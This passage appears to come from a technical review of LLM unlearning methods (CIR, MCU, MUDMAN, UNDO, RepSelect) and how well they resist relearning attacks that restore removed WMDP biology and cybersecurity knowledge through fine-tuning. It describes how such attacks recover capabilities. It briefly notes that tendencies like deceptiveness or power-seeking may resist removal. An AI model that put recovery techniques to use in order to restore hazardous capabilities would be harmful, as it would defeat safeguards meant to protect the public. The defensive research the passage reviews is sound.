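TOFU is artificial, with invented facts, rigid sentences and only ten authors to forget. Yoon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on Harry Potter knowledge from pretraining. Training on passages about Harry had little effect, even though they contained at least partial answers to five of the ten test questions, whereas training on trivia questions about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes restored much of the lost ability. In a third test, they took a biochemistry passage from the WMDP forget set and replaced its key terms with words like "kayaks" and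 "astrolabes". Training on the altered passage brought the answers back almost completely. However, this test had only five questions, and the altered passage still named one of the enzymes and kept words such as "cleaves" and "cells", so some of the topic remained.

The Paris measurements fit this account surprisingly well. The Madrid sentence, which states a different fact in the same words, overlapped with the Paris update by 84 percent. The Paris fact itself overlapped by only 54 percent in German, 16 percent in Russian and 4 percent in Portuguese.

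Other results are harder to explain this way. The Latin filler text in BLUR hardly resembles the forgotten questions. On Yoon and colleagues' similarity scale, which compares sentences letter by letter and runs from 0 to 1, the filler scores 0.18 and the passages about Harry score 0.19. These close scores may explain why the two worked equally well, but they don't explain why the filler worked at all.

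Sentence form clearly matters in some settings, but it can't fully explain Deeb and Roger's results. Their forget sets stated each fact in several wordings, and their attack used multiple-choice questions, yet it recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy on pretraining knowledge. In one dataset, the training and test facts came from different academic subjects. The rewordings were milder than those GPT-4o wrote for TOFU, so more variety might have reduced the recovery. But two methods resisted recovery on random birthdays, even though those facts all had the same form.

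### Dominant and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) looks for the cause in the geometry of the representations. It records the representations of forget-set text throughout an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they vary most. A few dominant components account for the great majority of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. For each component $v_k$, the paper measures how far relearning reverses the change that unlearning made:

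$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

$h_o$ is the original representation, $h_u$ the one after unlearning and $h_r$ the one after relearning. A ratio of 1 means complete reversal. The ratio was often above 0.9 for dominant components and much lower for minor ones. This pattern held across several unlearning methods, with both full fine-tuning and adapters, and with only a quarter of the forget set.

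A simplified, linear model of training gives a reason. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along a component and $T_r$ the number of relearning steps, then for some constant $c$

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r}.$$

Suppose one component has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90 percent of the change in the first, it has reversed about 2 percent of the change in the second. The derivation assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same dominant directions as the forgotten text. If it holds, this assumption would also explain why loosely related text can restore the capability.

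The paper also reports that unlearning changes the dominant components most. This result is less informative than it sounds because, according to the paper's theory, the change grows with a component's normal spread. Relative to that spread, minor components change about as much as dominant ones.

A more serious difficulty is that models unlearned with Sondej and Yang's filter, which removes common representations from the updates, show the same pattern yet resist relearning much better. With one unlearning method, the attack brought accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions to 55.8 percent without the filter and 37.2 percent with it. If dominant components recover easily in both models, their recovery alone can't bring the knowledge back. The paper's own remedy, aiming the unlearning at minor components, lowered accuracy after the attack only from 55.8 to 52.0 percent when used alone.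 Combined with the filter, it lowered accuracy from 37.2 to 31.6 percent.

These results favor Sondej and Yang's account, since most of the benefit came from filtering the updates. They aren't decisive, because the filter removes the dominant components of activations and gradients, which should help under either account.

### Telling the explanations apart

In all three accounts, unlearning mostly disturbs something that the forgotten text shares with harmless text, while the facts survive. The accounts also overlap. Sondej and Yang count the expectation that an answer follows "is" as a general feature, so a damaged sentence pattern is one example of their broader claim. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* suggests that dominant components carry both topical and syntactic patterns, though it doesn't test what they encode. If they do carry both, the geometric account may describe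 the same damage as the other two.

They still lead to different expectations about which text restores a capability:

| Test | General features | Sentence form | Dominant components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, new wording | Strong recovery | Little recovery | Depends on shared directions |
| New subject, same wording | Weaker recovery | Strong recovery | Depends on shared directions |
| Forget set in many wordings | Recovery continues | Recovery mostly stops | Recovery continues if the same components change |

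None of these papers tests all of this in one experiment. Such an experiment would start with facts from pretraining that nobody could guess, such as the years of minor events. Researchers would make one copy of the model unlearn the facts in a single wording and another unlearn them in many wordings, until both had the same test accuracy and retain loss. They would then fine-tune each copy on four kinds of text, combining the same or a different subject with the same or a different wording. Every text would need the same number of tokens and updates, and its own learning-rate search, to avoid the flaw in BLUR. Fine-tuning a model that had never learned the facts on the same texts would show how much a model can learn about the facts from the texts alone.

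If subject made the larger difference, that would support the explanation that features of the topic were damaged, and if wording did, it would support the syntactic account. To test the geometric account, the researchers could measure beforehand how far each text shares the dominant directions of the forgotten material, and see whether that predicts recovery better than subject or wording does. They could also skip fine-tuning and reset only the dominant components to their original values while the model runs, then only the minor ones. If recovery depends on the dominant components, resetting them should bring the answers back.

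The experiment that subtracted one direction per layer comes close to this last test, and its results differed by method. The subtraction completely restored the RMU model, which makes sense because RMU pushes all hazardous text toward a single point. The NPO model recovered less than half of what it had lost, so its damage was probably more spread out. Removed capabilities may not all return for the same reason, and an auditor would have to try several kinds of relearning text on each method. In the TOFU experiment, an auditor who tried only other questions about the same authors would have seen no names return and might have passed the model.

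## Removing what is specific and leaving shared features alone

If removed capabilities return because unlearning damaged features that the model also uses for harmless text, a developer can try to leave those features alone and change only what is specific to the unwanted facts. This would also ease the dilemma over biology, since the model would keep its features for cells and proteins and lose only particular hazardous facts. Sondej and Yang based their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), on this idea.

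### How CIR works

CIR changes only the MLP in each layer, the part that processes each token separately and seems to hold most of a model's factual knowledge. CIR filters both factors of the weight update, the activation $a$ and the gradient $g$, before multiplying them:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activations and gradients at each MLP matrix. The weights don't change during this first pass.
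2. Compute the mean and the principal components of the activations, and do the same for the gradients.
3. On the next pass, remove from each activation whatever lies along the mean and the 24 largest components. For gradients, remove the mean and the 36 largest.
4. Multiply what remains to get the weight update, and rescale the update to a fixed size. Training on some retain-set text at this point is optional but helps.
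5. Recompute the components after every pass, because they drift as the model changes. Stop when the model's loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has risen by 0.1 percent.

For activations, the filter in step 3 is

$$a' = a - (a\cdot \hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i ,$$

where $\hat m$ is the mean activation scaled to length 1 and the $v_i$ are the principal components. Each subtraction removes the part of the activation that points along one direction.

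An invented example with two numbers per activation shows the effect of removing the mean. Suppose the mean is $(6, 8)$, which has the unit vector $\hat m = (0.6, 0.8)$. The activation for the sentence about Madrid equals the mean, and the activation for the sentence about Paris is $(6.8, 7.4)$. An update built from one activation changes the output for another in proportion to their dot product. The ordinary Paris update therefore affects Paris with strength $6.8^2 + 7.4^2 = 101$ and Madrid with strength $6.8 \times 6 + 7.4 \times 8 = 100$.

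CIR first finds how much of the Paris activation lies along the mean, which is $6.8 \times 0.6 + 7.4 \times 0.8 = 10$. It subtracts $10 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and keeps $(0.8, -0.6)$. The filtered update affects Paris with strength $0.8 \times 6.8 - 0.6 \times 7.4 = 1$ and Madrid with strength $0.8 \times 6 - 0.6 \times 8 = 0$. Its effect on Paris is about a hundred times weaker than the unfiltered update's, which is why the rescaling in step 4 matters. Removing a principal component as well would leave nothing in this two-dimensional example, but the representations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so facts can still differ in many directions after filtering.

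CIR has no direct information about which features are harmless, so Sondej and Yang use frequency as a stand-in, assuming that whatever many texts share is probably irrelevant to any one fact. The exact number of components removed matters little between 12 and 48, but removing the first few from the activations is crucial.

The filter also needs an unlearning loss to supply the gradients. Sondej and Yang first tried losses that make the right answer less probable. The best of these stopped the model from producing the answer, but the model could still pick it out in a multiple-choice question. They then turned to the MLP's own output, which they call MLP breaking:

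$$L = \frac{\max(0,\; o \cdot o_0)}{\text{average of } \lVert o_0\rVert^2} .$$

Here $o$ is the MLP's current output on forget-set text and $o_0$ is its original output. The loss reaches zero once the two are perpendicular. An older method, Circuit Breakers, uses the angle between current and original representations. A model can also change that angle by adding a large irrelevant vector, which does more damage for the same amount of unlearning.

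In a test that allowed 0.5 percent disruption, Circuit Breakers left cybersecurity accuracy at 57.2 percent after a fine-tuning attack. Adding the filter lowered this to 43.7 percent, and then replacing the loss with MLP breaking lowered it further to 37.4 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the filter.

### Results before and after relearning

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports absolute scores for CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, using Deeb and Roger's design with 80 percent of the facts given to the attacker and 20 percent kept for the test. The score is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option, so guessing gives 25 percent.

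| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | n/a | 57.6 | n/a |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |

Before the attack, all four methods looked successful. Afterwards, only MLP breaking with CIR kept biology accuracy close to guessing, and even with that combination the model regained over a third of its original margin above guessing on cybersecurity. General ability was preserved, with MMLU accuracy at about 65 percent before and after. With the same combination, two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, scored between 30 and 42 percent after the attack.

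The filter did much less to help RMU resist relearning. This may be because the filtered RMU run raised the WikiText loss by 1 percent, ten times the limit Sondej and Yang recommend, and they had found that unlearning beyond that limit tends not to last. The filter did protect the model's general performance. After biology unlearning, MMLU was 63.7 percent with the filter and 45.5 percent with plain RMU.

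These scores come from few questions. A fifth of the 144 biology questions is about 29, so each question is worth more than three points, and differences of a few points between methods mean little. Test-taking skill may again account for part of the recovery, because a model unlearned by gradient ascent ended at 69.0 percent on biology, above the original's 64.0.

Sondej and Yang's headline figures are much larger. They say that, compared with the best earlier method, CIR lowers accuracy after the attack 80 times as much on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity, while disrupting general performance 30 times less. The accuracy ratios are so large because the earlier method barely lowered accuracy. If CIR lowers biology accuracy by 34 points, as in the table, a ratio of 80 means that the earlier method lowered it by about 0.4 points. If the earlier method had lowered it by twice as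 much, the effect would still have been negligible, but the ratio would have halved to 40.

The ratio for disruption comes from the stopping rules. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR at 0.1 percent disruption and let the earlier methods, which had achieved almost nothing by that point, continue to 3 percent. This favored the earlier methods, and CIR still did clearly better. But the absolute scores better indicate how much protection a developer would get.

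CIR also depends more on ordinary repair, meaning training on the harmless text in the retain set, than its rationale suggests. Without that training, accuracy after the attack was 51 percent on biology and 41 percent on cybersecurity. The filter makes unlearning less destructive, but at least on biology, CIR seems to need the training to remove enough knowledge within the 0.1 percent limit.

### Limits of selective removal

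The experiments covered 144 biology facts and 203 cybersecurity facts, each stated in three short sentences. The main obstacle to removing more is the forget set rather than computing time, since CIR took less than three seconds per fact on a single GPU. Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require orders of magnitude more facts, and existing collections consist mostly of harmless text. Experts would have to write better collections, which would be dangerous to publish. The forget set might also need translating, since unlearning a fact in English barely affected it in Russian or Portuguese.

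A larger forget set could also make the frequency assumption less reliable, because CIR finds its common directions in the forget set itself. If thousands of sentences concerned one pathogen, features for that pathogen might become common enough for the filter to protect them, though nobody has tested CIR at that scale.

The attacker in these tests trains on other facts, so the tests measure how well the model resists recovering the removed facts, not how well it resists learning them from training data. CIR deliberately leaves the features for general biology intact, so anyone who has the removed facts should be able to teach them to the model easily. CIR may therefore force an attacker to find the dangerous material, but it does little to slow down someone who already has it.

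Sondej and Yang also don't expect the method to work on tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking. A fact about one virus uses fairly rare representations, but the representations behind a tendency may appear in many kinds of text, in which case CIR would treat them as common and leave them unchanged. A developer would need another way to decide which directions to protect.

### Minor Component Unlearning

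Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) applies nearly the same projection at a different point. CIR leaves the loss as it is and filters the update. MCU removes the mean and the main components from the representations before computing the loss, so the loss asks for change only in the minor components. With MLP breaking, it becomes

$$L_{\text{MCU}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{P(o)\cdot P(o_0)}{\lVert P(o_0)\rVert^2}\right),$$

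where $P$ removes the main directions. MCU computes these directions once, from the original model, and the number removed varies between 1 and 64, depending on what works best.

MCU came from the finding that relearning most easily reverses changes in dominant components. In the previous section's cybersecurity results, it helped when added to CIR but did little by itself. On biology, adding it to CIR lowered accuracy after the attack from 29.7 to 26.4 percent, a difference of about one question.

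*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* emphasizes the gap between accuracy before and after the attack, which MCU reduced from 17.0 to 5.7 points on cybersecurity. This makes MCU look better than it is, because half of the reduction came from a higher score before the attack, 25.9 percent instead of 20.2, and an attacker cares only about the score afterward. Sharpness-aware minimization, an alternative addition to CIR, looks for weights where small changes make little difference to the loss. Its accuracy after the attack was 28.5 percent on cybersecurity, better than MCU's 31.6, but 31.4 percent on biology, worse than MCU's. With so few questions, it's hard to tell which method is better.

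MCU did make the model more resistant to an attack aimed at MCU's own mechanism. The attacker trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activations on the known facts. Accuracy on the other cybersecurity facts rose to 35.8 percent with CIR alone and to 28.7 percent with CIR and MCU. This is a useful stress test but not a realistic attack, because anyone who has the original model can ask it the questions directly.

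### Choosing weights one at a time

Before CIR, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried to select which individual weights to change. They reasoned that pretraining has already tuned the weights very finely, so damage is easy to cause and hard to repair. Some researchers do the opposite and deliberately damage the whole network before rebuilding it.

MUDMAN decides for each weight whether to allow an update. If $g_u$ is the unlearning gradient for that weight and $g_r$ the gradient from ordinary training on the retain set, then

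$$g_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The signs agree for about half of the weights, and for these a small step that unlearns the forget set should also improve the model on the retain set. MUDMAN takes $g_r$ from a running average to avoid relying on one batch of text. It also rescales the unlearning gradients, which otherwise shrink as unlearning proceeds. It computes these gradients on a copy of the model that it keeps training to relearn the forget set, because unlearning tends to switch a capability off before erasing it, and gradients can't be used to locate a capability while it is off.

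Sondej and colleagues report a 40 percent improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker, and attribute most of it to the sign rule. They removed TAR's first stage to simplify the comparison. The models were small, from 14 million to about a billion parameters. Even without unlearning, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was only 43.5 percent after the attack, so unlearning could lower it by less than 19 points before it reached the level of guessing. The attack also had a fixed length, and a longer one might have recovered more.

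The researchers also had partial success with a tendency, using questions and answers about cruelty to animals. The sign rule helped somewhat, but training against the copy didn't help. They suggest that cruelty may be "shallower" in the model than skills or knowledge.

CIR grew out of a weakness in the sign rule. The retain text never uses exactly the same weights as the knowledge that unlearning will damage, so the rule misses some harmful updates. Sondej and Yang found that the Paris update's damage to Madrid followed whole rows and columns of the weight matrix and varied from weight to weight within them. In that example, masking rows and columns instead of single weights cut the damage from 33 percent of the intended effect to 5 percent.

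### Neurons or directions

Masking a row or column amounts to removing one number from the gradient or the activation. Sondej and Yang found this still too coarse and attributed the problem to superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have numbers by using each number for several features. On this view, a feature is a direction across many numbers, and removing one number damages several features at once.

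New research on neurons, the units inside an MLP, challenges part of that picture. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. If each neuron served only one function, a developer might remove a capability by switching off the right neurons, and an auditor could check which ones had changed.

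*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these halves have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be counted.

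*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break representations into simpler parts. Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of a Qwen model raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. It also found that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some mix unrelated ones.

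Facts are still hard to remove from a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But one of their examples is a neuron that adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Gospel writer. The neuron has a clear function, but switching it off to remove a piece of hacking knowledge would also weaken a piece of Bible knowledge. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

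The number of neurons involved adds to the difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Direct attempts to remove neurons have worked poorly so far. Sondej and colleagues switched off the neurons most active on the forget set and least active on the retain set, and found that removing individual weights worked far better. They used a model with 14 million parameters. Cammarata would expect neurons in such a small model to cover broader concepts than those in a large one, so removing neurons might work better in a large model. Sondej and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Lo, Cohen and Barez that a model soon represents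 a removed concept again, using neurons with similar meanings.

CIR doesn't need superposition in the neurons to work. Even if every neuron represented only one feature, the sentences about Paris and Madrid would still activate many of the same neurons, and the filter would still remove that common pattern. Superposition may also exist in one part of the network and not another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. The activations that enter an MLP come from the residual stream, so CIR can remove directions from them even if the MLP's neurons have no superposition.

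For now, the case for using neurons to audit unlearning is stronger than the case for using them to remove knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of publicly available models before and after unlearning the WMDP cybersecurity material. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the comparison helped show how. An auditor could use such a comparison alongside a relearning attack, especially when there are too few test questions to get a precise result from the attack.

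## Damaging the network and rebuilding it by distillation

CIR is designed to change as little of the network as possible. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues instead damage the whole network and then use computing power to rebuild only the abilities they want to keep. The idea came from the experiment in which a bilingual model was trained to copy the outputs of an English-only oracle and still relearned Korean quickly.

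### Same outputs, different weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. At each token the student minimizes

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\Vert\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and $p_S$ the student's. The sum is zero only when the two agree completely.

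Two students, each with 100 million parameters, learned to match the oracle's predictions. One started from the bilingual model's trained weights and the other from random weights. The training text was half English and half Korean, so both students learned the oracle's poor predictions on Korean as well as its good predictions on English. Both ended up almost indistinguishable from the oracle.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, trying ten learning rates and recording the attacker's best result at each point. The student with the bilingual model's weights learned Korean quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The result was the same for larger models in arithmetic, where the oracle knew addition and subtraction and the attacker tried to bring back multiplication and division.

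The oracle answers exactly as a model that never studied Korean would, so an unlearning method that works only on outputs could hardly do better than match it. No test of a model's answers can therefore establish that a capability is gone. Lee and colleagues conclude that training can drastically change a model's behavior while leaving its underlying capabilities intact. The bilingual student probably kept its features for Korean and learned not to use them, though the experiment measured relearning speed and didn't look for those features directly.

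A developer normally has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used models unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt as teachers. MaxEnt trains a model to assign equal probability to every token on forget-set text. They distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized student for as many steps as the original pretraining. Every student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some relearned almost as slowly as the oracle.

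The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher solved only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 80 percent for the MaxEnt teacher, and still solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3 percent. A student copies whatever its teacher can still do, including what the teacher should have forgotten.

### Unlearn, add noise, distill

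Distilling into random weights costs as much as a second pretraining run. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts partway between the unlearned model and a random one:

1. Apply a standard unlearning method to the original model. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher, then damage the copy by shrinking all its weights and adding noise.
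3. Distill the teacher into the damaged copy. Stop when the copy reaches 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or when it has gone through the pretraining data once.

The damage in step 2 follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N .$$

$N$ is a set of random weights like those of an untrained network, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ scales the noise. The copy is undamaged when $\alpha = 0$ and completely random when $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

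Most of the experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the noise very faint. In an invented example with a weight of 0.5, a noise value of 0.2 and $\alpha = 0.6$, the damaged weight is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.212$, compared with 0.2 without noise. Lee and colleagues found that $\beta$ mattered much less than $\alpha$, and that shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

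Shrinking every weight to 40 percent of its size erases nothing, because multiplying by 2.5 would restore the model exactly. So when $\beta$ is zero, the resistance must come from step 3, in which training rebuilds the broken network and ends up with different weights.

To measure the trade-off, Lee and colleagues attacked each model and compared its performance $P$ on the forget task with two reference points:

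$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}} .$$

The filtered model is the oracle. Suppose that after an attack the unlearned model scores 80 percent, the filtered model 20 percent and the UNDO model 35 percent. UNDO's robustness is then $(35-80)/(20-80) = 0.75$, or three quarters of what perfect filtering would give.

More damage made the removed capability harder to bring back, but the model also needed more training to repair. For Korean the two rose roughly in proportion, and $\alpha = 0.2$ was enough to help noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At $\alpha = 0.6$, repair took about 35 percent of the pretraining data for language and 20 percent for arithmetic. At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60 to 80 percent of the compute of retraining, and it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of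 the pretraining data.

UNDO is still expensive, even though it saves 20 to 40 percent of the cost of full retraining. It makes more sense when a developer already plans to distill, as many do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Unlearning first then adds little to the cost, but it protects only the smaller model.

The results on a real model are less convincing. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, and Lee and colleagues could afford 300 million for the repair, or 0.015 percent as many. Anything beyond light damage left the model badly impaired:

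| Damage ($\alpha$, with $\beta = 0$) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% (guessing) |

Lee and colleagues settled on 0.25. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP material compared with MaxEnt or RMU alone, but it lowered the MMLU score by about five points, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. They attribute this to the short repair, which is plausible. If Gemma needed 35 percent of its pretraining data, as the small language model did, the repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used.

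### Distance from the original weights

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar recommendation based on experiments with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain without the forget set. The main model was a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, trained on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 pictures of airplanes, chosen because they looked unlike most airplanes. A model can recognize typical airplane pictures whether or not it was trained on them, so they would not have been a useful test. A model retrained without the 500 unusual pictures classified fewer than half of them correctly.

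Siddiqui and colleagues applied a range of existing unlearning methods and then fine-tuned each model on the retain set alone. For several methods, including Circuit Breakers and SCRUB, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50 percent to nearly 100, while the retrained model's accuracy barely changed. Because the fine-tuning used none of the forgotten pictures, what the models had learned from them must have stayed in the weights. A simple privacy test, which uses a model's errors to predict whether a picture was in its training data, did not detect this. It was right 51.6 percent of the time for SCRUB and 52.2 percent for the retrained model, where guessing gives 50.

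The distance between the original and unlearned weights better predicted how well unlearning resisted reversal. Siddiqui and colleagues calculated this distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Methods that held up better had moved the weights further than the methods that failed, which had moved them very little. The researchers also blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions to see whether accuracy collapsed at any of the blends, which it did for the retrained model but not for SCRUB. This test predicted resistance less reliably, because a method designed to produce such a collapse moved the weights only a short way and was easier to reverse.

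They then designed methods to increase the distance. The simplest, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight, then trains the model on the retain set. The table compares it with a method that moves the weights more gradually, by training on the retain set with a penalty on large weights.

| Method | Passes through retain set | Test accuracy | Forgotten pictures, before attack | Forgotten pictures, after attack |
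|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | 1 | 93.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Weight penalty | 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 66.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5% | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

One pass with noise produced more resistance than a hundred passes without it. But neither method matched the retrained model, and both reduced the classifier's accuracy. Across all the methods, the most resistant had the lowest test accuracy.

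Deliberately increasing the distance improved resistance, so the link between them is more than a correlation, but distance can't be the whole cause. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves the network computing exactly the same function and just as easy to fine-tune. A developer could produce a large distance this way without removing any capability. The method that maximizes distance directly also failed on a larger classifier, ResNet-34, when Siddiqui and colleagues reused the settings from the smaller one.

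*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also repeatedly mixes random weights into a trained model, but for a different reason. A network's weights usually have a higher condition number before training than after, so moving them back toward a random state should slow relearning.

### Is damage necessary?

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a removal lasts only if the developer damages the network enough to force a real rebuild. Sondej and Yang found nearly the reverse. In their 50 runs, only the unlearning done before the retain loss rose by 0.1 percent survived an attack. When they let CIR continue until the loss had risen by 1 percent, the model became less and less likely to produce the answers but gained little resistance to attack.

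Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "damage" to mean different things. Sondej and Yang's limit applies to performance, while Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far the weights moved. A rebuilt model can perform almost as well as before even if its weights are very different.

This also suggests how both could be right. On Sondej and Yang's account, harmless text restores forgotten facts because it repairs shared features that unlearning broke. With UNDO, the developer repairs those features before release, using a teacher that doesn't give the forbidden answers, so an attacker's harmless text has less to repair. But UNDO stops at 95 percent of the teacher's performance, which looks like far more disruption than 0.1 percent, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. SCRUB also trains on the retain set while it unlearns, and the forgotten pictures still came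 back.

The attackers differ too. Lee and colleagues' attacker trains on Korean itself, which even the oracle would eventually learn from such training, so their experiments measure how well a model resists acquiring a capability. Sondej and Yang measure resistance to recovery instead, because their attacker trains on other facts. CIR could therefore resist recovery well but do little to slow acquisition.

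Damaging the network could be necessary for removing a broad ability but not for removing a single fact. The most common patterns in Korean text are a large part of knowing Korean, and CIR's filter would protect them, as it might protect a tendency. A single fact depends on rarer patterns, which a developer might change without rebuilding anything.

Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit this neatly. Its setup was close to Sondej and Yang's, in that the targets were individual pictures and the attacker had none of them. Yet models that moved further still resisted better, possibly because none of the methods tested filtered out shared features. Moving further may help among methods that change a network indiscriminately, but the experiment doesn't show whether a small, well-aimed change could do as well. Results from small image classifiers may also not carry over to language models.

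The best evidence that a targeted change can work comes from *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), which explicitly responds to Lee and colleagues. Their method, a successor to CIR, sums the weight gradient over the whole forget set, finds its strongest directions and damps the top 512 instead of deleting them. It then changes the weights in a single step. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes, a tiny fraction of the time a rebuild takes.

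To test RepSelect, researchers unlearned the WMDP biology facts from Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned the model on about half of them, and measured the probability it gave to each token of the other answers. After this fine-tuning, the probability was 16.8 percent for the original model, 14.8 percent for one unlearned with NPO, and 3.8 percent for one unlearned with RepSelect.

In the same paper, Sondej and colleagues also loosened the 0.1 percent rule, rerunning RepSelect with higher limits on how far the model's predictions on Wikipedia text could drift. As the limit rose a hundredfold, the probability after the attack fell from 7.7 to 0.5 percent. MMLU accuracy stayed close to the original 71 percent for the first tenfold increase, then dropped to 61 and finally 49 percent. Allowing more damage therefore increased resistance. But even at the tightest limit, RepSelect left a lower probability than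 the standard methods, which left it above 11 percent at every limit.

Which part of the network is changed seems to matter more than how much the change disrupts it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* gives weak support for this. It compares three versions of one method, each of which raised the WikiText loss by 0.1 percent. After the attack, cybersecurity accuracy ranged from 31.6 to 37.6 percent, depending on which components the method left out of its loss. The support is weak because that difference amounts to only two or three questions.

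RepSelect did much less against a broad target. When Sondej and colleagues used it to remove a tendency to give answers that encourage cruelty to animals, the probability per token after fine-tuning was about 13 percent below its original value. They point out that this reduction compounds over tokens, so a particular 50-token answer would be about a thousand times less likely ($0.87^{50}$ is about 0.001). But an attacker can accept any of the many wordings of a cruel answer, so this calculation is less informative about a tendency than it would be about a fact.

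It is unclear why further disruption helped so little with CIR and so much with RepSelect. The two methods use different losses, and the experiments measured both disruption and recovery differently. In early experiments, Sondej and colleagues also found that longer runs made RepSelect less resistant, which fits the CIR result better than the later RepSelect result.

These papers also don't compare UNDO and RepSelect under the same attack. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether UNDO removes facts that the attacker lacks, and RepSelect hasn't been tested against an attacker with millions of tokens of the forbidden material. Both groups used WMDP, but with different models, attacks and scores.

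## Training a model against a simulated fine-tuner

At its strongest, UNDO left a model about as slow to relearn a subject as one that had never studied it, but an attacker who has the forbidden material can still teach it to the model. To prevent that, a developer has to make the model unusually bad at learning one particular task. In several methods, the developer simulates the attack during training by fine-tuning copies of the model on the blocked task, and adjusts the original weights until the copies learn it badly. It is hard to do this without also making the model bad at learning everything else.

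### Non-transferable learning

This line of work began with a method that didn't rehearse anything. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted to protect the owners of commercial image classifiers, so that a customer could use a classifier on agreed kinds of data but not on others. Their method needs a source domain, where the model should work, and an auxiliary domain, where it should fail. In slightly simplified notation, it minimizes

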